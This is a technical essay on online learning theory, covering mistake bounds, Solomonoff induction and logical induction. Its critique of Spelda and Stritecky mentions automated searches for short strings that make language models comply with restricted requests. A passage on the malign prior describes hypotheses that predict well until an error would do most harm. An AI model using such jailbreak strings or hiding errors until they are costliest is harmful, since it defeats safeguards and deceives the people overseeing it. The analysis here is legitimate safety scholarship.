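Suppose the truth lies in class $k$, which has dimension $d$. Expert $k$ makes at most $d$ mistakes, so the sum of its index and its mistakes never exceeds $d+k$, and the learner never follows an expert with a larger sum. The learner therefore ignores every expert with an index above $d+k$, and it drops any other expert by the time that expert has made $d+k$ mistakes. At most $d+k$ experts can each cause at most $d+k$ of the learner's mistakes, so the learner makes at most $(d+k)^2$ mistakes in total.

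If the truth is in class 5 and that class has dimension 3, the bound is 64 mistakes. A closer count lowers this to 36, because expert 1 can cause at most 8 mistakes, expert 2 at most 7, and so on. A designer who knew beforehand that the truth was in class 5 could have guaranteed at most 3 mistakes.

The order of the classes matters a great deal. If the same class came 1,000th, Lu's bound would be about a million. Littlestone and Warmuth had already found a much better way to combine infinitely many experts, with at most a constant times $\log i + m_i$ mistakes, where $m_i$ is the number that expert $i$ makes. A simple version gives expert $i$ an initial weight of $1/(i(i+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1. The learner predicts by weighted vote, and whenever it errs, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Those experts held at least half the total, so each mistake cuts the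 total to at most three quarters of what it was. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $(3/4)^M$. Expert 1,000 has made at most 3 mistakes, so it still has at least one eighth of its initial weight, and

$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^M \ \ge\ \frac18\cdot\frac{1}{1000\cdot 1001}.$$

This limits $M$ to 55. However, the user cannot calculate that figure in advance, because she doesn't know which class contains the truth. As mistakes accumulate, she can rule out classes that would have implied a smaller bound, but she can never tell from the count how many mistakes are still to come.

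A pointwise bound also requires Nature to fix the truth at the start. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) studies a harder game in which Nature may keep switching hypotheses, provided that some hypothesis in the class always fits the answers so far. A uniform bound still holds in this game, because at every point some fixed hypothesis would have produced the same history. A pointwise bound may not hold. For example, if the class consists of all rules that answer 1 on only finitely many inputs, Nature can contradict every prediction, because any finite run of answers fits some rule in the class. A learner could face this harder game if its human overseers' standards drift.

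The harder game also affects whether a program can do the learning. Kalociński and Steifer show that some classes can be learned in the harder game by an abstract learner but not by any program, even though a program can list all their hypotheses. If Nature fixes the truth, a program can learn any class whose hypotheses a program can list, with a pointwise bound.

### When the bound depends on more, or the truth is elsewhere

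In the agnostic setting, finite bounds no longer hold, and Lu instead studies regret, the learner's total mistakes minus those of a given hypothesis. If the class has a single hypothesis, regret is zero. If the class is larger but is a countable union of classes with finite dimension, regret after $T$ questions grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the hypothesis. For all other classes, no learner can keep regret within any fixed power of $T$ below 1. In the second case, regret per question shrinks towards zero, but total regret has no limit. With a constant of 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner would make about 1,000 extra mistakes in a million questions and 10,000 in a hundred million.

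Lu had left open which classes allow the weaker guarantee that the learner makes finitely many mistakes on each sequence of questions, where the number may depend on the sequence. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) has since settled this. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the proof, and the main theorem has a version for the proof checker Lean. The learner ranks all possible finite sets of labelled examples in one fixed order. It selects the lowest-ranked subset of the examples it has seen and predicts from that subset alone. A class has the guarantee exactly when some ranking meets two conditions. Sets of examples that contradict each other must never lead to the same selection, and for each true hypothesis, the selection cannot keep moving down the ranking forever. Every mistake moves the selection down, so the learner can make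 only finitely many.

This guarantee is strictly weaker than the pointwise one. Lu's example uses threshold rules on the countable ordinals, an uncountable ordered set in which every descending sequence is finite. A learner that lowers its threshold to the input where it made each mistake eventually stops making mistakes, but no learner has a mistake bound that depends on the target alone. When the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for anything a computer can read, the two guarantees are achievable for the same classes, because the weaker one is possible only for countable classes and every countable class has a pointwise bound. Lu's earlier conjecture, which proposes a different criterion based on trees with uncountably many branches, remains unresolved for uncountable sets of inputs.

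### Turning a count into a deadline

As the switching example showed, a mistake bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, because Nature controls the timing. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, Nature loses this control, and a mistake bound can be converted into a PAC bound. Littlestone mentions this conversion only briefly, but a simple version is easy to derive.

Let the learner change its rule only after a mistake. Stop training as soon as one rule has classified $r$ examples in a row correctly, and deploy that rule without further learning. If the mistake bound is $N$, the learner goes through at most $N+1$ rules. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ passes $r$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon r}$, so the chance of ever stopping at such a rule is at most $(N+1)e^{-\varepsilon r}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough that

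$$r \ \ge\ \frac{\ln\big((N+1)/\delta\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $N = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $r$ is about 1,000, and training will end within about 21,000 examples. This is wasteful, since by the counting argument of the previous section about 2,100 examples are enough for a class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses. If $N$ is unknown, the user can require longer runs from later rules, splitting $\delta$ among them. She will then know when to stop, but not how many examples it will take in advance.

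The conversion provides a deadline for training, but it assumes that deployment inputs come from the training distribution, and it replaces a limit on the total number of mistakes with an error rate. At a rate of 1%, the frozen rule could make about 10,000 mistakes on the next million inputs. If the learner had kept getting feedback and updating, it would have made at most 20 mistakes in total.

Converting in the other direction can fail for classes like thresholds, and it can also fail for computational reasons. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, cite a result by Blum that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, some class is efficiently learnable in the PAC model but not with a mistake bound.

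### How much safety a count provides

If a developer knows $N$ and the truth lies in the class, she can claim that the system will make at most $N$ errors. This is a strong claim because it holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs. How much safety it provides depends on how much harm each error can do. If the damage from any one error has a known limit, the total damage is at most $N$ times that limit. Twenty errors hardly matter if the system files emails, but they could kill twenty people if it sets drug doses. An error at the worst possible moment, perhaps because a hypothesis was chosen to err then, still counts as only one of the $N$. Regret bounds can assign different losses to different errors, but they too limit only the sum.

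The bound also holds only if the learner updates before it answers again. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system run in parallel and get feedback only at the end of each day. All of them can make the same mistake on the same day, so a bound of 20 mistakes for one learner becomes 200,000 for all the copies together. If nobody notices an error, which is more likely when an AI system's work is hard to check, the learner gets no correction and can repeat the error without limit.

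### Can anyone calculate the bound?

*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a class has a uniform mistake bound. For a finite class written out as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each hypothesis, known algorithms can compute the Littlestone dimension, but they take $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for a table of size $n$. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) shows that, under a strong assumption about the hardness of the logic problem 3SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the dimension to within a factor that grows more slowly than $\log n$. A program that always outputs 1 already gets within a factor of $\log n$, because the dimension is never larger than $\log n$.

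Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, use this kind of hardness to argue that nobody can predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it answers a restricted request. They treat each possible response as a hypothesis about which tokens belong in it, and they count a mistake wherever the model departs from the safest response. The best worst-case bound on these mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses, and nobody can approximate that dimension efficiently. They call this unpredictability "safety symmetry" because it applies to attackers as well as responsible users, and they suggest that developers keep the safe responses private to preserve it.

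The argument assumes that users can reach the model only through prompts, that the model can produce the safe response, and that users can look up whether a given token belongs to a given response. Even if we grant all this, the hardness results don't support the conclusion, because they concern the best possible bound and a slightly worse one is easy to get. Anyone with the lookup table can run the halving algorithm, which makes each prediction in a single pass through the surviving hypotheses. For a trillion safe responses, it makes at most 39 mistakes. Manurangsi and Rubinstein remark that no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound, and Spelda and Stritecky rely on this remark, but it can only be true of bounds close to the optimum. Manurangsi adds that the results don't rule out an efficient learner that makes at most twice the optimal number of mistakes.

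The hardness is also a worst-case property. The theorems show that no fast algorithm succeeds on every table, and the proofs build hard tables out of logic or graph problems. Some of Manurangsi's proofs start from random graphs, which makes certain random tables hard as well, but nobody has shown that the safe responses of an actual model resemble them. In their argument about attackers, Spelda and Stritecky assume that the set of safe responses comes from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's construction, but developers do not produce safe responses that way. An actual model also does not run the standard optimal algorithm, so its number of mistakes could be well above the dimension of the class, and it could make no mistakes on a particular request. A developer can test the model to estimate how often it answers unsafely, without knowing the dimension.

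Spelda and Stritecky illustrate the argument with a few prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two reasoning models. They choose a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe response, lay its tokens along a path in a tree, count 13 edges between them, and take 13 as the mistake bound. But a response's length is not a Littlestone dimension. A class containing only that sentence has dimension 0, and a class of dimension 13 needs at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ hypotheses. When they give GPT-4o the paper, it begins its answer with the chosen sentence. They count this as a correct prediction of a bound of at least 13, although the model makes no mistakes on that sentence.

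Only one real result supports the case for protection against attackers. Manurangsi and Rubinstein show that Nature's task is also intractable, because an efficient way to find the worst next question would let us build the whole mistake tree and measure its depth. This would hinder an attacker trying to force as many mistakes as possible. But most attackers need only one harmful answer. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite an automated search for short strings that make a model comply with a restricted request when added to it, and strings found on one model often work on others.

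## What does Solomonoff dominance guarantee?

The weighted vote in the previous section gave each of infinitely many experts a share of the initial weight, and the mistake bound was smaller when a good expert had a larger share. Ray Solomonoff had already proposed a predictor of this kind in 1964, for a hypothesis class that contains every probability distribution a computer program can calculate. The predictor's central property, dominance, implies a finite error bound for each of these distributions, and the proof takes only a few lines.

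### The universal mixture

The task is to predict a sequence of bits one at a time. A process called the environment generates the bits, and $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the sequence begins with the string $x$. The environment may be random, like a coin toss, or deterministic, in which case $\mu$ gives probability 1 to every prefix of a single sequence. The theory assumes that some program can calculate $\mu$, but the bits need not be independent, and their pattern may change over time.

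The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program). An endless sequence of zeros has very low complexity. A sequence that repeats the results of 1,000 coin tosses forever usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the results.

Solomonoff's predictor $M$ is a weighted average of all the hypotheses $\nu$ in the class, each with prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$:

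$$M(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

As with the binary codes for structural risk minimization, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Every term in the sum is at least zero. If we drop all of them except the one for the true environment, we get

$$M(x) \ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

This is dominance. $M$ never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of its true probability, however long the string is.

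$M(x)$ can also be defined as the probability that the universal machine's output begins with $x$ when its program is a sequence of coin tosses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, recall that the two definitions agree up to a multiplicative constant, so using this one adds a constant to the bounds below, which the examples ignore. The sum also has to include hypotheses whose programs may run forever without printing the next bit, because no algorithm can find and remove them all. $M$'s probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can therefore add up to less than 1, but the bounds still hold.

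### From dominance to error bounds

In a deterministic environment of complexity $K$, every beginning of the true sequence has true probability 1, so by dominance $M$ gives it probability at least $2^{-K}$. Suppose the learner predicts whichever bit $M$ makes likelier. Each time it errs, $M$ had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so $M$'s probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability started at 1 or less, so after $m$ errors it is at most $2^{-m}$. It can't fall below $2^{-K}$, so $m$ is at most $K$. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the learner makes at most about 1,000 errors in total.

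In a random environment even a predictor that knows $\mu$ will often guess wrong, so the bound instead compares $M$'s probabilities with the true ones. By dominance, $\ln(\mu(x)/M(x))$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every string. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term, given the bits before it, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a single bit, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities (Pinsker's inequality). Putting these steps together gives

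$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(M(1|x_{<t}) - \mu(1|x_{<t}))^2\big] \ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. For a complexity of 1,000 bits the right-hand side is about 347. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has twice this figure because it adds the squared errors for both symbols.)

The sum of the squared errors can be finite only if the errors tend to zero, so $M$'s probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one. In the example, the expected number of steps at which $M$ is off by more than 0.1 is at most 34,700. The total squared error is also unlikely to be much larger than its expected value. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a bound of this kind for error measured by the Hellinger distance. In the example, the expected total Hellinger error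 is at most 693, and the chance that the total exceeds 693 by 20 or more is below one in 20,000.

Decisions based on $M$ are nearly as good as decisions based on the truth. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers any loss between 0 and 1 per step. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ has an expected total loss of $L$, a predictor that uses $M$ has an expected total loss of at most $(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2})^2$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and $L$ is 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,076,000.

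The main argument for Solomonoff's result is its breadth. PAC bounds require independent examples from one distribution, whereas Solomonoff's single predictor has a finite bound on its total error in each computable environment, including those whose behaviour changes over time.

### A separate budget for each environment

The guarantee is pointwise, because the budget grows with $K(\mu)$ and $K(\mu)$ has no upper limit. No other learner could have a fixed budget that covers every $\mu$. As we saw for sequences with finitely many 1s, for any $m$, one of them contradicts a deterministic learner's first $m$ predictions and is 0 from then on. A program can store the first $m$ bits, so the sequence is computable and its complexity is at most about $m$ plus a small multiple of $\log m$. So $M$'s budget of $K$ errors is close to the best possible in terms of $K$.

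The error bound can still be much too large for a particular environment. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a sequence in which every symbol is the same full-colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. If the image is typical noise, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and the standard bound allows errors in the millions. But any sensible predictor would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. The paper proves a second bound, on the errors still to come, which replaces $K(\mu)$ with the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that can use the data so far as input, plus a term for the complexity of the current time. After the first image, this second bound is only a small constant.

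The user cannot calculate either budget, because no algorithm can compute $K$. An upper limit on $K(\mu)$ is enough for a bound, and any program for $\mu$ gives one, but a user who had such a program would not need to learn $\mu$. If she knows only that some program of at most 1,000 bits generates the data, she has a uniform bound over the finite class of environments with such programs.

The budget also depends on the universal machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", with a "gruesome" one, on which the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, predictors based on the two machines can disagree about the next bit. An environment's complexity differs between two machines by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.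 If that program takes 10,000 bits, a budget of 1,000 errors on one machine could become 11,000 on the other. For any environment, someone could also design a universal machine that has a one-bit program for it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called identifying "natural" machines the most important open problem about universal induction, and probably the hardest.

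Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run. The predictors based on any two machines dominate each other, and by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions almost surely merge as the data accumulate. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that it doesn't solve the problem in the short run. After any finite number of zeros, the theory still provides no reason to expect another zero unless we have a reason to prefer one machine. The theorem also guarantees only that the predictions merge eventually, so the user can't learn from it when she may stop worrying about her choice.

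### Errors can come arbitrarily late

In a programming language with exponents, a program that prints $10^{10^{100}}$ zeros and then ones forever takes a few dozen characters, or a few hundred bits. $M$ will almost certainly predict 0 when the first 1 arrives, because the all-zero hypothesis has a large prior weight and has matched every earlier bit. This single error is well within the error bound, but nobody could wait long enough to see it.

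The delay in this example is easy to calculate, but in general that is impossible. Take any $n$-bit program that eventually halts, and consider the sequence with a 0 for each step it runs and 1s after that. We can describe this sequence with the program and a fixed number of extra bits. Let $B(n)$ be the longest running time of any $n$-bit program that halts, which is a version of the busy-beaver function. If some computable function $f$ satisfied $f(n) \ge B(n)$ for every $n$, we could find out whether any $n$-bit program halts by running it for $f(n)$ steps. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this, so no such $f$ exists. Therefore, for any computable deadline based on $K$, there is an environment in which $M$ errs after the deadline.

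For each $k$, there is a deadline after which $M$ makes no more errors on any deterministic sequence of complexity at most $k$. This is because there are only finitely many such sequences, and $M$ makes finitely many errors on each. Wu and Santhanam found the same structure behind eventual guarantees, an increasing sequence of classes that each have a deadline. But here no program can calculate a safe deadline from $k$.

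$M$'s accuracy at a given step also depends on how easily a program can describe the step's number. Hutter notes in the 2009 list that on a computable sequence, $M$ assigns the wrong bit at step $t$ a probability of at least about $2^{-K(t)}$. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits or more to describe, but $2^{20}$ takes very few. After a long run of zeros, $M$ therefore assigns a much higher probability to a change at step $2^{20}$ than at most of the neighbouring steps. The total error stays within its finite bound, but the probability of the wrong bit shrinks more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. Chernov and colleagues say that universality "precludes useful statements about the prediction quality at particular time instances", whereas for independent data from a simple class the error after $n$ observations is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$.

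Late errors may not be accidental. The malign-prior argument concerns hypotheses that predict well until an error would do the most harm.

### Predicting with one hypothesis

$M$ averages over infinitely many hypotheses. For deterministic hypotheses, this gives it a much smaller error bound than predicting with only the shortest program that fits the data so far. Each error may eliminate only one program, and as many as $2^K$ programs may be no longer than the true one. If $K$ is 20, a learner that uses the shortest program could make about a million errors, whereas $M$ would make at most about 20. When $M$ makes an error, at least half of its remaining weight was on the wrong bit or on no bit at all, and all of that weight is eliminated.

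Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved a corresponding result for random environments. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) compare it with the bound for the mixture in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. If the true hypothesis has prior weight $w$, the expected total error (again in Hellinger distance) is at most $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and $21/w$ for the single hypothesis with the highest current weight. The bounds are about 7 and 21,500 when $w = 2^{-10}$, and about 693 and $2 \times 10^{302}$ when $w = 2^{-1000}$. Legg and colleagues report that some constructed examples reach the larger bound, though the actual error is much smaller in many important cases.

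In PAC learning, by contrast, the shortest rule that fits the data has a good error bound, because independent examples test all the hypotheses at once. An arbitrary sequence can contradict the hypotheses one at a time, each only after the learner has started using it.

### Failures on individual sequences

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that $M$ converges to the truth with probability one, so convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. Researchers long hoped to show that $M$ converges on every sequence that looks typical of its source. The standard definition of "typical" is Martin-Löf randomness, which requires a sequence to pass every effective statistical test. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one.

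Hutter and Muchnik showed that at least some universal predictors do not converge to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence. They built a predictor that puts eight ninths of its weight on one hypothesis designed for the purpose and the rest on an ordinary universal predictor, so it still dominates the whole class. They also defined a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. On a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero, the predictor gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of at least 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2. Losses on other steps must offset these gains, because no universal predictor can gain without limit over the true probabilities on a Martin-Löf random sequence.

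This predictor was contrived, but Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, showed that every weighted average of this kind fails on some Martin-Löf random sequence, whatever the machine or weights. They also cite a result by Kenshi Miyabe that convergence does hold on all 2-random sequences, which meet a stricter standard of randomness. The negative results concerned fair coins. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's result, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, to any computable environment in which the probability of the next bit always stays at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

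Other predictors avoid these failures. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it does not dominate the whole class, and its rate of convergence was still unknown when Lattimore and Hutter wrote. Milovanov's predictor, from *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020), uses the computable distribution that best explains the data so far. Its expected sum of squared errors is finite, as it is for $M$, and the sum is also finite on each Martin-Löf random sequence.

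Saarinen thinks the failures undermine the common description of Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard for learning. They do refute a natural reading of the theorem. But a user whose data come from a computable $\mu$ will encounter a sequence on which the predictor fails with probability zero, and the bound on her total expected error is unchanged. She should be much more worried that the theorem sets no time by which the errors must become small.

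### What a computable learner can do

No program can calculate $M$. A program can produce estimates of $M(x)$ that rise towards the true value, but it can't compute how close they are. Defenders of $M$ usually reply that it is an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and Solomonoff called it a kind of "gold standard".

But a computable approximation must lose the property that makes $M$ attractive. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. We run the predictor, make the first bit the opposite of its prediction, and continue in the same way forever. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor is wrong at every step. (The same construction against $M$ yields a sequence that no program can generate, so it doesn't contradict $M$'s error bound.)

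Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, because a program that defeats a predictor needs only a copy of it and a few extra instructions. Legg and colleagues prove that a predictor that eventually predicts every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. Such predictors exist, with complexity not much above $n$. But for any consistent formal system, there is a value of $n$ above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability. They put this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. A developer might therefore have a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits but be unable to prove that it does.

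Neth argues that the approximation reply also undermines the earlier reply about the choice of machine. Predictions based on different machines merge because the universal predictors dominate each other. Two computable approximations need not, since each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the other may give that sequence a positive probability. In such a case, a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that one of the predictors must assign a positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data. We could accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, but they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can thus have a predictor whose arbitrary choices wash out in the end, or one that a computer can run, but the theory does not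 provide both at once. (The limiting beliefs of a logical inductor, a computable kind of reasoner, do dominate $M$.)

### If no program generates the data

All the error bounds so far assume that the true environment is in the class. Chernov and colleagues don't see this as much of a restriction, because all physical theories are computable or have computable probabilities. The assumption can also fail slightly without much harm. Suppose the data come from a coin with an uncomputable bias. A program can still calculate the average of the predictions for all possible biases, and $M$ dominates this average. The total divergence between $M$ and the truth then grows without bound, but only like $\tfrac12 \ln n$ after $n$ tosses, which adds about 7 over the first million tosses.

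A sequence can also be partly predictable. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and no program can generate the odd-numbered bits. Hutter's 2009 list included the question of whether Solomonoff's method would learn the even bits, which "every child" could soon predict. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that it does, at least for a version of $M$ rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. If a computable rule sometimes makes a prediction and is always right when it does, this version eventually predicts the same bits as the rule, whatever the other bits are. The theorem doesn't limit the number of errors before that happens.

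Legg and colleagues mention the expert-advice methods that grew out of the weighted vote. These algorithms need no assumption about the truth, but their bounds limit only regret.

An uncomputable environment that always did the opposite of what $M$ predicted would make $M$ err at every step. The bounds also assume that the predictions don't influence the data. Hutter notes that the known convergence results are much weaker for AIXI, an agent that uses a version of $M$ to choose actions, because its actions affect what it observes.

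## What does the logical induction criterion guarantee?

Solomonoff's predictor learns from observations, and no program can run it. A reasoner with limited computing time can also be unsure about mathematics. The 87,653rd digit of π follows from the definition of π, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly give "that digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the claim about the digit is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a criterion for reasoning well under this kind of uncertainty and gave an algorithm that meets it.

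### Beliefs as prices

Every day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. A separate program, the deductive process, adds a finite number of proved sentences to a list each day.

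A trader is a rule that turns the history of prices into buy and sell orders, and the reasoner must accept every order at its published prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, so the computing time allowed grows as the days pass.

The strategy must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price the reasoner set. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price.

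The axioms neither prove nor disprove many sentences, so these never reach the list, and a trader's shares may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited sum until the theorem reaches the list, and then its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

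The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. For every such trader with limited losses, there is an upper bound on its winnings that holds on every day and in every plausible world. The guarantee is therefore pointwise in the traders, and the criterion doesn't specify how large each bound is. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days.

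### Properties that hold in the limit

Many properties follow from the criterion, and the proof of each describes a trader that would exploit any market without that property.

The criterion guarantees, for instance, that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, which the criterion rules out. The limiting prices also form a coherent probability distribution, which assigns probability 1 to every theorem, 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that the axioms don't decide.

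Giving every theorem probability 1 in the limit is easy, since a program could price everything at zero and raise the price of each theorem to $1 once it finds a proof. A logical inductor can assign high prices to theorems before their proofs are found. If an efficient program writes out one theorem a day, and $\phi_n$ is the theorem of day $n$, then the inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to $1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share when $\phi_n$ cost less than, say, 90 cents, wait for the proof and collect at least 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. As $n$ grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the program giving one of these outputs on input $n$ tends to 1, even though running the program might take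 far longer.

Inductors also learn frequencies. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

All of these are statements about limits. For each list of theorems there is a day after which the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ stays above 90 cents, but no single day works for all lists. On any day $N$, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences, so some theorem has a price of zero that day. That theorem can be the $N$th entry in a list of otherwise trivial theorems. The list is still efficiently computable, because a program only needs to store one unusual sentence, and the inductor's price for that entry on day $N$ is off by the largest possible amount.

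### Nobody can compute a deadline for one theorem

A weaker guarantee would let the deadline depend on the sentence. Every theorem has such a deadline because the theorem's price converges to $1. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate these deadlines for all theorems, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs.

Suppose there were a computable function $f$ such that, for every theorem $\phi$, the price of $\phi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ on every day after $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. We could then find out whether any given sentence $\phi$ is provable by running two searches side by side:

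1. Look for a proof of $\phi$. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Look for a whole number $c$ and a day $n$ later than $f(\phi,1/c)$ on which the price of $\phi$ is at most $1-1/c$. If such a pair turns up, answer "not provable".

If $\phi$ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't, because for every $c$ the price is above $1-1/c$ by the deadline. If $\phi$ is not provable, the first search can't succeed. But the limiting price of $\phi$ is then below 1, so for a large enough $c$ the price is at most $1-1/c$ on all sufficiently late days, and the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether $\phi$ is provable. No algorithm can do this for every sentence in such a theory, so $f$ cannot exist.

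Solomonoff's predictor had the same difficulty, since a computable bound on the time of its last error would have solved the halting problem. We also can't tell from a sentence's price history where its price will settle. A sentence that has been priced at 95 cents for a million days may be a theorem whose price will approach $1, an undecidable sentence whose price will stay near 95 cents, or a false sentence that will later be refuted.

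### How the algorithm works

The algorithm has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, protects the reasoner against a single trader. Given the trader's strategy for day $n$, it searches for prices at which the resulting trade can't gain more than $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose we adjust a set of prices by raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's trades vary continuously with prices, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. MarketMaker tries rational prices until it finds some that are close enough. Since the permitted gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the trader's total gain never reaches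 $1.

The reasoner has to resist infinitely many traders at once, so the algorithm merges them into one. In the merged trader, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's profits. The second part, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of $b$ dollars and shrinking any order that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world. If the trader would never have lost as much as $b$ dollars, Budgeter does not change its orders.

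The third part, TradingFirm, works through a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. Trader $k$ joins the firm on day $k$. For every whole number $b$, the firm runs a copy of the trader with a budget of $b$ dollars and multiplies that copy's orders by $2^{-(k+b)}$. The scaled budgets add up to 2 dollars, so the firm can't lose more than that.

Each day MarketMaker sets prices to limit the firm's gains, which total less than $1. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the firm's fixed share of that copy's profits, however small, would be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

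The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

### The argument over rates

In 2017 a critic objected, in an online discussion among alignment researchers, that the criterion discards all information about rates. It depends on whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, not on how quickly the market removes the opportunity. Results about several traders are therefore pointwise. On any given day, all but finitely many traders have yet to join the firm, so knowing only that the market will resist every trader gives no information about how well it is resisting a particular one that day.

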